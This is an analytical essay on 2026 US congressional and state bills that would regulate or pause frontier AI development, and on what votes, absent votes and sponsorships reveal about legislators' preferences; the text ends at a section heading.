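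In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

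On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). SB 53 has no such minimum. The largest developers would also have to hire auditors licensed by the department. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance (2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

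On the same day, two other House members, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, announced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). State legislators had dropped this requirement after SB 1047. Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a similar bill in the Senate in September.

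The proposals then became much stricter. In September, Reuters reported that the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar (cited in Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would have given developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

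Three more texts followed in November and early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government stop a dangerous model, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main restraint | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Federal testing before release | In committee |
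| Great American AI Act | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Published frameworks and audits; overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Frameworks that meet federal minimums; licensed auditors | Referred to two committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Ability to shut a model down | Introduced |
| Senate draft | 2 Republicans and 1 Democrat negotiating | Duty of care; power to block models; overrides state laws | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
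| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat); Obernolte not signed on | Outside verification; power to block models, but no binding safety standards | New bill |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Government approval before each release | New bill |
| SAFE AI Act | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | Binding standards; government evaluators inside companies; power to block models | Discussion draft |

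The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, is the strictest of these bills. It would let the government require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other rules would take 18 months to start.

On the illustrative scale that puts SB 53 at 2 and SB 1047 at 5, the July FRONTIER Act might be at 3 and the MONITOR Act at 6. SB 1047 left the developer to judge first whether a model was safe to release, whereas the MONITOR Act would give that decision to a regulator. No American legislature has held a floor vote on a frontier bill as strict as the MONITOR Act. A roll call on it would have been especially useful because each no vote would have indicated an upper limit on how much restraint that member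 wanted.

### The bills that committees did approve

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Most of them probably came from one House Science Committee meeting on 25 June. The tallies below are from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

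| Subject of the bill | Committee vote |
|---|---|
| Putting the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, into law | Unanimous |
| A national computing resource for AI researchers | 29–0 |
| AI literacy in schools | One no, from Mike Kennedy (Republican) |
| Measuring data centres' use of energy and water | One no, from Daniel Webster (Republican) |
| Six others, on training data, education, model documentation, the origin of digital content, AI flaws and the workforce | Unanimous |

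As Roll Call describes them, none of these ten bills would require a frontier developer to do anything. Several offer developers voluntary guidelines or tools. A member who wanted no restraint on developers could have voted for all ten, so the votes are almost no evidence of members' willingness to restrain them.

The committee's unanimity also depended partly on keeping two amendments from a vote. Obernolte, who sponsored the CAISI bill, thought its budget of $20 million a year was "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment before a vote. Luz Rivas, who had voted against SB 1047 in the California Assembly before she moved to Congress, wanted to add a study of how data centres affect nearby communities. She did not offer her amendment because, she told the committee, "the majority threatened to pull the bill if I even offered this amendment". Brian Babin, the Republican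 chair, answered that he encouraged debate but that members should not assume the committee would consider every amendment. Funding for AI model testing might have split the committee, and it bears more directly on restraining developers than anything the committee did vote on.

It is unclear whether any committee voted on the FRONTIER Act. Saxena mentions a measure with transparency, incident-reporting and audit requirements, which fits that bill, but the measure may not have been one of the 11. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 24 August that the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam was still pushing for a September markup, where a committee amends and votes on a bill. Any vote that Saxena counted would therefore have come within about three weeks. The bill went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee,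 so approval from only one would normally not have been enough to send it to the floor.

AI bills have stalled after committee approval before. The House Science Committee approved nine with bipartisan support on 11 September 2024, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024). One of their subjects was AI literacy in schools, which the committee was voting on again two years later. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors have to reintroduce them and seek committee approval again.

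### Why the bills stalled

A shutdown of the House floor probably delayed the Science Committee's bills in 2026. *Conservative rebellion keeps House floor frozen* (McCarthy and Hill, 2026) reported on 30 June that a handful of Republicans had blocked floor business, angry that the Senate had not passed an elections bill. Even the yearly defence policy bill was stuck. The floor was still shut on 13 July, according to *Vance cancels appearance in front of House Republicans* (Bullis, 2026). But the shutdown can't explain what happened to the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced ten days later. By the autumn, House leaders had floor time for other contested legislation, including a bill on data centres' energy costs, passed on 16 September, and a permitting bill, passed on 1 December (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American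 Energy*, 2026).

Preemption did more damage, particularly to the June draft. Industry and many Republicans wanted one national standard, while the groups most worried about advanced AI refused to give up state laws in exchange. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stricter regulation, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". According to Tech Times, House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

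The draft's failure is therefore not evidence that Congress wanted less restraint. Suppose state laws put developers at 2 on the scale and the draft would have put them at 2.5. A member who ignores what states might do next would support the draft if their ideal point is above 2.25. But suppose members expect the states, if left alone, to reach 4 within three years. The choice is then between 2.5 and 4, with a midpoint of 3.25. A member at 4 loses (4 − 2.5)² = 2.25 if the draft passes and nothing if it fails, so this member opposes it. A member who wants no rules loses 6.25 if it passes and 16 if it fails, so this member supports it. Support would then show an ideal point below the midpoint, whereas a yes vote on SB 53 shows one above it.

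The Senate draft had the same problem, along with a dispute over who would run the safety tests. To reach 60 votes, it needed at least seven members of the Democratic caucus to accept the override of state laws. On 16 September, more than a dozen organisations, including Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, sent their minimum conditions to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The letter, published by ARI (2026), asks for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. Meeting the last condition would have made the bill much less appealing to those who wanted a single national standard.

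The Senate case is odd because the majority leader and a committee chair, who control the agenda, were writing the bill themselves. Cruz had cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, and said in September that he might hold one after all. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected senators to introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week. Yet Hashim and colleagues, writing in December, don't count a Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill among the serious ones under consideration. Most likely, the negotiators couldn't agree on a text that would get 60 votes, although disagreement among the three senators would have had the same result.

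Some senators blamed a crowded calendar. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished work, including election security and the budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", as Stanciuc reports from an Associated Press survey of members. Both remarks are consistent with a legislature that doesn't oppose restraining AI developers but gives other business priority, though a senator who wanted to avoid a vote could also find them convenient.

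The evidence for White House opposition is weaker. The administration wanted to preempt state laws and offered child safety laws in return, which made bills that left state laws alone less attractive to Republican leaders. But it did not oppose federal checks on models in principle. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing, and a White House task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A president who can achieve some of this through executive pressure has less reason to seek a law, and he may prefer to keep his discretion.

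Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act about a month before the end of the Congress. The revised FRONTIER Act had only slightly more time. The SAFE AI Act was still a draft that nobody could vote on; *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) dates from 19 November. It would be unreasonable to infer anything from the lack of a vote on these three.

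### Whose preferences the silence reflects

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is different, because it had been waiting for more than a year. A chair who holds a bill that long has made a choice, and a simple version of the spatial model shows what can be inferred from it. Assume that once a bill reaches the floor, members amend it until it matches the ideal point of the median member, m. The chair, with an ideal point of c, compares that result with current law at 0 and releases the bill only if m is closer to c than 0 is. That requires

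c > m/2.

If the median member is at 4, a chair at 1.5 will hold the bill and a chair at 2.5 will release it, even though only the chair's view differs between the two cases. If the median is at 2, the chair at 1.5 will release the bill, because the floor would no longer go so far beyond what the chair wants. In this model, a chair with mild views is more likely to block a bill when the rest of the chamber wants strong rules.

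The model doesn't account for the more ordinary possibility that a chair who likes a bill may hold it because it would lose. So a year without action could mean that the chamber wanted strict rules and the chair didn't, or the reverse. The first is easier to believe in Cruz's case, because he had tried to stop states from regulating AI only a few months before Hawley introduced the bill. But he also helped draft a bill that would let the government block models, which suggests he would accept fairly strong federal rules if they came with preemption. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was a plain testing mandate and had no preemption provision.

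In principle, House members can bypass a committee chair with a discharge petition, which forces a bill out of committee and onto the floor if a majority of 218 members sign it. Signatures are public, so majority-party members who sign openly defy their leaders. Signing a petition for one of these bills would be better evidence of a wish to restrain developers than most aye votes in the California or New York legislature.

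### Signatures in place of votes

Cosponsoring a bill is less risky than defying a party leader. A member signs on, puts out a statement, and usually never faces the consequences, because few bills become law. But cosponsorship is voluntary, so it is still some evidence of a member's views.

A missing signature is weak evidence of a member's views. Suppose 30% of House members want the restraint in a bill, and 5% of them sign it early, compared with 1% of the rest. A signature then raises the probability that a member wants the restraint from 30% to 68%, while a missing signature lowers it only to 29%. The FRONTIER Act started with six names out of 435, or 1.4% of the House, but that count doesn't show how many members would have voted for it.

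The number of sponsors was also partly a choice. Restrepo calls the balance of three Republicans and three Democrats deliberate, and sponsors who want an even split may turn away volunteers from the more eager party. Four of the six sat on Energy and Commerce, one of the committees that had to approve the bill, which suggests that the group wanted to pass something. Subramanyam's push for a markup also suggests this, since a member who only wanted credit for signing would not have needed to ask for a vote.

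Obernolte's missing name on the revised FRONTIER Act is more informative than the other 400-odd missing names because he led the July version and has clearly thought about the subject. The most obvious explanation is that he wanted a milder bill, but he may instead object that the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, since the July bill's sponsors had promised uniform national standards. In that case, he could still support giving the government power to block a model. Trahan has said that the two are still talking, so he may yet sign on.

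Maloy's signature on the SAFE AI draft is probably the best evidence of a House Republican's willingness to restrain AI developers. The draft is the strictest of the group and leaves stronger state laws in place, and no other Republican signed it to share the blame. But a discussion draft commits her to less than a bill would, because a sponsor can drop any part of it before introduction.

Letters are harder to use as evidence. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul took a political risk with their 2025 letter against the ban on state AI laws, but most letters carry no such risk. Signers also tend to say what Congress should not do, and a member can oppose preempting state laws without favouring any particular rule for developers. The September letter to Thune and Schumer did ask for particular rules, but advocacy groups signed it, so it is evidence of the pressure on senators rather than of what they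 wanted.

### A change of gatekeepers in January 2027

Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, and all the bills described here will have lapsed by then. They will choose the Speaker and the Senate majority leader, hold most seats on the House Rules Committee, and chair the House Energy and Commerce, House Science, and Senate Commerce committees. Trahan and Scott Peters, another of the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors, would be in the majority on Energy and Commerce if they keep their seats on the committee.

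The new chairs may not all want strict rules. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee in the outgoing Congress, was one of eight House Democrats who wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047. If she becomes chair, a federal bill as strict as SB 1047 would have to get past her. She might see a federal bill differently, since one of the letter's arguments was that companies could avoid SB 1047 by incorporating in another state.

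The leaders who will set the floor schedule have made few promises to hold votes. Trahan has argued that Democrats can't wait until the 2028 election to deliver the safeguards that voters want, according to Hashim and colleagues. In September, Schiff asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" and called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Both are sponsors pressing their own bills, but neither can bring a bill to the floor, and their statements don't commit the party's leaders to hold a vote.

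The last Democratic Senate majority did not produce a frontier AI law, although the Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills with bipartisan support on 31 July 2024. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) called the bills unlikely to pass that year because only a few months remained, and suggested that Schumer, then majority leader, may have hoped to attach some of them to bills that Congress had to pass. The new majority will have two years to pass legislation.

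A bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Suppose state laws keep developers at 2 on the scale, the senator who would cast the 60th vote has an ideal point of 3, and the president's is 2.5. The Senate can pass any bill between 2 and 4, but the president will sign only those below 3. A Democratic chair who wants the MONITOR Act, at 6, can get it a hearing and a committee vote, but it won't become law. The change of control does affect which proposals members have to take a position on. The House can pass a bill by a simple majority, so the first federal roll call on frontier developers may well happen there.

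That roll call would need careful reading too. Leaders who expect a filibuster or a veto can schedule a strict bill to put Republicans on record against it, and Democrats with doubts could vote for it knowing it won't become law. Leaders could also keep a bill off the floor because it would split their own members, as SB 1047 split California's Democrats.

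## No vote on pausing or capping AI training, and the nearest substitutes

No American legislative chamber appears to have held a recorded vote on halting, pausing or capping the training of frontier AI models, even in a non-binding resolution. This is fairly certain for Congress and for the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois, where such a vote would have been national news. It is less certain for the other 47 states, where legislators introduce so many AI bills that one chamber's vote on a symbolic resolution could easily have gone unnoticed.

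California came closest to voting on a pause or cap with SB 1047, but the bill would have let developers train models of any size if they met its safeguard and shutdown requirements.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which would pause AI training, has been before Congress since September 2026. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced the proposal on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September.

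The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, defines this as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the first test as exceeding human ability, a higher bar than the summary's.

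The bill would halt development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to send the department their plans before building a system and get its approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

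The pause is meant to be temporary, but another part of the bill might make much of it permanent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Another is the capacity to hack into computers. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models already do both. If a court read the list as broadly as Reason does, developers couldn't legally keep some of the models they already have. That would go beyond a halt in training, which is marked 10 on the illustrative scale.

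Sanders and Casar named no other members of Congress as sponsors when they announced the bill, although others may have signed on since. The bill has not had a floor vote and, like the other federal bills, will lapse in January 2027.

### Why a missing vote is not a no

A sincere no on a halt would put a member's ideal point below 5. Without a vote, there is no such limit.

A California Assembly member who voted aye on SB 1047, which is at 5 on the scale, has an ideal point above 2.5 if the vote was sincere. The member could be at 3 or at 10. Treating the missing vote on a halt as a no would place the member between 2.5 and 5, and would count every supporter of SB 1047 as an opponent of a pause.

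No member of any legislative chamber has had the chance to vote on a training halt, so the lack of votes differs from California's "no vote recorded", which marks a member who did not vote when a bill came up.

The lack of a vote is very weak evidence about a chamber as a whole. Suppose there is a 5% chance that most members would support a pause. Suppose also that leaders would hold a vote within a few months 10% of the time if most members supported it, and 1% of the time if they didn't. Seeing no vote then lowers the chance of majority support from 5% to about 4.6%. The Sanders–Casar bill appeared less than four months before the end of the Congress, with an election in between, so even a popular bill might have run out of time.

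### Three explanations

Time aside, there are three main reasons why nobody has held a vote, and each would leave different evidence behind.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too few members want a pause | Few members sponsor the bill even after months of requests; private vote counts are low |
| Leaders are protecting members from a hard vote | Many members sponsor the bill, but leaders refuse it a hearing or block it as an amendment |
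| Sponsors want to avoid a visible defeat | Sponsors pass up chances to force a vote, or ask leaders not to schedule one |

The bill probably hasn't had a vote mainly because it lacks support. Cappelletti wrote that it faced "long odds" in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Some people who worry about advanced AI wouldn't support it either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, might even attract some Republicans. His interest in a narrower bill suggests he doubts the full one could pass.

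The evidence that leaders are protecting their members is weaker. Republican leaders ran both chambers in 2026 and could have scheduled a vote on the bill to divide Democrats. Mitch McConnell tried this in 2019 with the Green New Deal, a climate resolution. Almost every Democrat voted "present" and it failed 0–57, so the vote is very little evidence of what Democrats thought of the policy. Republican leaders may not have repeated the tactic because a superintelligence ban would be awkward for their own members too. The issue doesn't split neatly along party lines, as Sanders attended a conference on AI in September 2026 alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. But the leaders may also have thought the bill wasn't worth the floor time.

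Sponsors also have some reason to avoid a vote, since opponents could cite a lopsided Senate defeat, say 85–15, for years. Sanders can also get much of what he wants without a roll call. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that even if the effort failed, it showed that he saw an audience for more aggressive AI policy. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives wanted possible presidential candidates to prioritize the ban, and quoted Sanders saying that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

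Sanders's record is evidence against fear of a bad result as the explanation, though. He has repeatedly forced votes that he was sure to lose, such as those on blocking arms sales to Israel. Special rules guarantee a vote on arms sales but not on an ordinary bill, but he could offer a pause as an amendment during a budget vote-a-rama. Other senators would object that it had little to do with the budget, and the vote on whether to waive that objection would probably be recorded. If he let such a chance pass, fear would become a more convincing explanation.

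The new Congress should make it easier to tell these explanations apart. Casar will again lead the Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries (Birenbaum 2026, *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*). He can therefore ask Jeffries for floor time directly. If most of the caucus sponsored the skinny bill and Jeffries still kept it off the floor, that would suggest leaders were protecting other Democrats. If only a dozen members sponsored it, weak support would probably be enough to explain the lack of a vote.

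Even a vote on the full Sanders–Casar bill wouldn't clearly show whether a legislator supports a pause. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), wrote that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposed the bill because its permanent ban went too far. A legislator who agreed with him would vote no, and so might one who liked the whole idea but didn't want a new cabinet department or long prison sentences. A vote on a temporary pause alone would be much easier to interpret.

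### New York's halt on large data centres

Training a frontier model takes a data centre full of chips, so limiting data centres could in principle limit training. On 4 June 2026, in the last hours of its session, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* describes the act's main provision as a one-year halt on certain permits for large data centres.

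The halt would apply to facilities that draw more than 20 megawatts at their peak, according to the office of State Sen. Kristen Gonzalez (*NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). That is enough power for roughly 14,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, they would take about seven months to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in most frontier AI laws. Newer chips would be faster. The limit is therefore low enough to cover any new site built for frontier training, but it would also cover many sites that do other work.

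The halt is close to 0 on the scale as a restraint on frontier developers. A developer that couldn't build data centres in New York could build them in Texas and keep training in its existing ones.

The votes are still among the more informative on an AI-related bill because so many members opposed it. If half of those voting in the Assembly wanted this halt, an aye vote would raise the probability that a member wanted it from 50% to at most 69%, compared with 59% for the RAISE Act. The true figure is probably lower, because Democrats had held 103 seats the year before and a party-line vote would produce about 102 ayes.

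New York's legislators had split differently on the RAISE Act. Only one senator voted against it, so nearly all of the 16 senators who opposed the data centre halt had supported the RAISE Act, missed that vote or joined the Senate later. In the Assembly, at least 16 Republicans had voted for the RAISE Act. If both votes had reflected the same wish to restrain AI, legislators should have split more similarly on them.

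### Power bills, water and jobs

The people who argued publicly over New York's halt talked mostly about its effects on residents.

| Who | Position | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Kristen Gonzalez, Senate sponsor | For the bill | Environmental review, electricity and water rates, labour protections |
| Earthjustice, an environmental law group | For the bill | Energy bills and health |
| NY Renews, a climate coalition | For the bill | Renewable energy, protection for communities, the power of technology billionaires |
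| Governor Kathy Hochul | For a halt by executive order | Utility bills, water, noise |
| Lexington Institute, a think tank | Against the bill | Jobs and investment, especially upstate |

Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* opens by claiming that one in four New Yorkers already can't afford their energy bills. NY Renews' *Gov Hochul* (2026) groups the moratorium bill with measures on plug-in solar panels and deaths from extreme heat. On the opposing side, Lexington Institute's *Gov. Hochul’s Data Center Moratorium Veto Deliberations* argues that upstate New York badly needs the construction and skilled trade jobs.

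The bill's other provisions fit these reasons. *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026) reports that they include measures to protect households from higher costs and requirements to use renewable energy. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, data centres drawing 5 megawatts or more would also have to pay prevailing wages and use American iron and steel. None of these provisions depends on what an AI model can do. Some legislators may have voted for the bill because they feared advanced AI, but a member with no interest in that subject had plenty of other reasons to do so.

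Every seat in New York's legislature was also up for election that November, and Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) called data centres one of the midterms' most heated issues. Voters notice when their electricity bills rise, but probably few of them knew that the RAISE Act existed. Far more people were therefore paying attention to this vote, which gave members more reason to take a popular position, whatever they thought of the bill.

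Even so, most New York legislators voted to stop part of the AI industry from expanding for a year, which is evidence against the claim that legislators would never do so. They were responding to problems their constituents already felt, whereas the case for a pause on training would have to rest mainly on harms that haven't happened yet.

### What the governors did

On 14 July, without waiting for the bill, Hochul signed an executive order creating the country's first statewide moratorium on very large data centres. *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the moratorium will last up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the power grid. Hochul said that progress shouldn't come with higher utility bills, damage to water supplies or noise (King, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*,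 2026). Her staff told Axios that an order was the fastest route and that she was still working with the legislature.

The order covers fewer data centres than the bill, because it starts at 50 megawatts. Hochul did not sign the bill itself that day, although Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban* reported that she had. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) still listed it as undecided in September, and NY Renews was asking her to sign it after she won re-election in November. On 23 November, *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reported that she had just signed 40 bills and vetoed 21. The highlights included a vetoed measure on scrutinising utility companies but not the data centre bill, which would almost certainly have been the main news if she had acted on it. She has very probably not decided yet, and has until the end of the year.

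She could also demand a rewrite, as she did with the RAISE Act, so some members may have voted yes expecting a milder law.

Maine's legislature had passed a statewide halt before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She objected that the bill didn't exempt a project with strong local support, according to Tom's Hardware. This suggests she might have accepted a halt with that exemption. Neither the vote nor the veto shows whether she or Maine's legislators would limit AI training.

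### A national halt on data centres

Sanders has proposed a federal version, and a vote on it would be a much better substitute for a vote on training. On 25 March 2026 he introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York presented it as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" in his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The findings in the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe.

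Developers couldn't escape this halt by moving to another state, but they could build abroad or keep training in existing data centres, so training would grow more slowly but wouldn't stop. A no vote would be ambiguous, since a member might object to losing construction jobs, but an aye would be better evidence of a wish to restrain developers than an aye on New York's bill. The bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee and hasn't reached the Senate floor.

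### Chip exports to China

Congress has voted on limiting who can train advanced AI, but the limits were aimed at China. Training depends on chips that American companies design, so restricting chip sales to China makes it harder for Chinese developers to compete.

| Measure | Vote | Main effect on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Annual defence bill, including the GAIN AI Act | Senate, October 2025: 77–20 | Chipmakers would have to offer chips to American buyers before selling them to China |
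| Remote Access Security Act | House, January 2026: 369–22 | Export controls could cover renting chips over the internet |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee, January 2026: 42–2, with one member voting present | Congress could block sales of advanced chips to China |

The Senate's 77–20 vote is the least useful of the three, because senators were voting on the whole defence bill and not only on its chip provision, which negotiators later dropped. The House vote was on a single subject, but so many members voted aye that one member's aye tells us little. If we had put the chance that a member wanted the measure at 50%, an aye would raise it to 53% at most. The committee vote covered only a few dozen members. A bipartisan Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) went to the Banking Committee on 30 April.

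All three votes are consistent with two opposite views about American developers. Members who want the United States to build superintelligence first have good reason to keep chips from China, and so do members who would accept a pause at home but fear that China would use it to catch up. Cappelletti notes that competition with China has been one of the main arguments against sweeping restrictions, so many members who vote for chip controls may also oppose a pause. But Sanders and Casar also list export controls among the ways to stop superintelligence from being built abroad.

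The votes show that members will sometimes accept a cost to a large American technology company, because chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales. But those lost sales can leave more chips for American frontier developers. The GAIN AI Act was designed to have that effect, so a developer that wanted to train a larger model could have supported it.

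## Lawmakers' words and the price of their votes

Bernie Sanders has asked Congress to pause AI development but has not forced a vote on a pause. When New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act 58–1, only its sponsor spoke about it. Legislators' speeches therefore don't reliably match their actions. Legislators risk almost nothing by giving speeches, and they seem to have risked little in most votes on frontier AI bills, so the most useful evidence comes from members who had something to lose.

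### What nine legislators said and did

The table compares nine legislators' words with their records. Each had a dated occasion to speak about AI and has cast a relevant vote or sponsored a relevant bill. The first four have warned about AI or called for limits, the next two have put the industry first, and the last three have said little or asked for little. The nine aren't a random sample, so the number of matches doesn't show how often legislators in general act on their words. Members of Congress have had very few chances to vote on AI, so some of their records are mostly lists of bills. The statements by Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, and Ted Lieu come from CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

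| Legislator | Statement | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, US Senate, independent | March 2026: wanted a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" | Sponsored bills to halt data centres and ban superintelligence; voted to strike the ban on state AI laws |
| Adam Schiff, US Senate, Democrat | September 2026: asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" | Introduced the MONITOR Act later that year; voted to strike the ban |
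| Ted Lieu, US House, Democrat | July 2026: saw "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing" | Announced a bill two weeks later requiring a shutdown capability |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene, US House, Republican | June 2025: said stopping states from acting on AI could be dangerous | Had voted in May for the House bill that would have stopped them |
| Steve Scalise, US House, Republican | July 2026: said state AI laws were "hurting innovation" | Voted for the same House bill |
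| Zoe Lofgren, US House, Democrat | August 2024: signed a letter warning that SB 1047 might drive companies to incorporate elsewhere | Voted against the same House bill, as every Democrat did |
| Devon Mathis, California Assembly, Republican | August 2024: wanted "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something" | Voted for SB 1047 that day |
| Markwayne Mullin, US Senate, Republican | June 2025: said he hadn't paid attention to the ban | Voted to strike it about a week later |
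| Jeremy Cooney, New York Senate, Democrat | June 2025: explained his votes on two other bills but not on the RAISE Act | Cast the only vote against it |

Greene is the only member whose vote plainly contradicts her words, and she said she hadn't known the ban was in the bill. She later threatened to oppose the bill over it, but the Senate removed the ban first.

Scalise's words have also gone further than his actions. He told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", and as majority leader he helps decide what the House votes on. Yet the House doesn't appear to have held a standalone vote on overriding them. He may lack the votes. Either way, members who want less regulation can make strong statements without having to vote on them, just as members who want more can.

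Lofgren's letter is better evidence than her vote. Every Democrat opposed the House bill, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, whereas in the letter she publicly opposed a bill that most of her party's state legislators supported. Schiff's and Lieu's bills match what they said, but introducing a bill also requires little of a legislator. *Regulate, Promote, or Study* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) sorted state AI bills by purpose and found that one in four only set up things like task forces and studies. Counting the AI bills a member has sponsored would therefore overstate how much that member wants to regulate.

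### Why a costly vote is better evidence

Suppose a vote for an AI bill costs nothing, so most members vote yes whether or not they want restraint. Now suppose that a yes vote may bring a well-funded opponent at the next election. Many supporters lose their nerve, and almost all of the indifferent members drop away. With invented but plausible numbers, an observer who starts at 50% would update like this:

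| | Yes votes among members who want restraint | Yes votes among the rest | Probability after a yes | Probability after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free vote | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Costly vote | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

When supporting a bill is politically risky, a yes vote is much stronger evidence of a member's views, but a no vote is weaker evidence, because supporters who fear the consequences may vote no along with real opponents. If a bill fails after its opponents spend heavily, the no votes could reflect the spending more than what members think of the bill.

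This only works if members can foresee that their votes will hurt them politically. A legislator who votes yes and is surprised by an attack a year later hasn't shown any willingness to endure it.

### Two networks of donors

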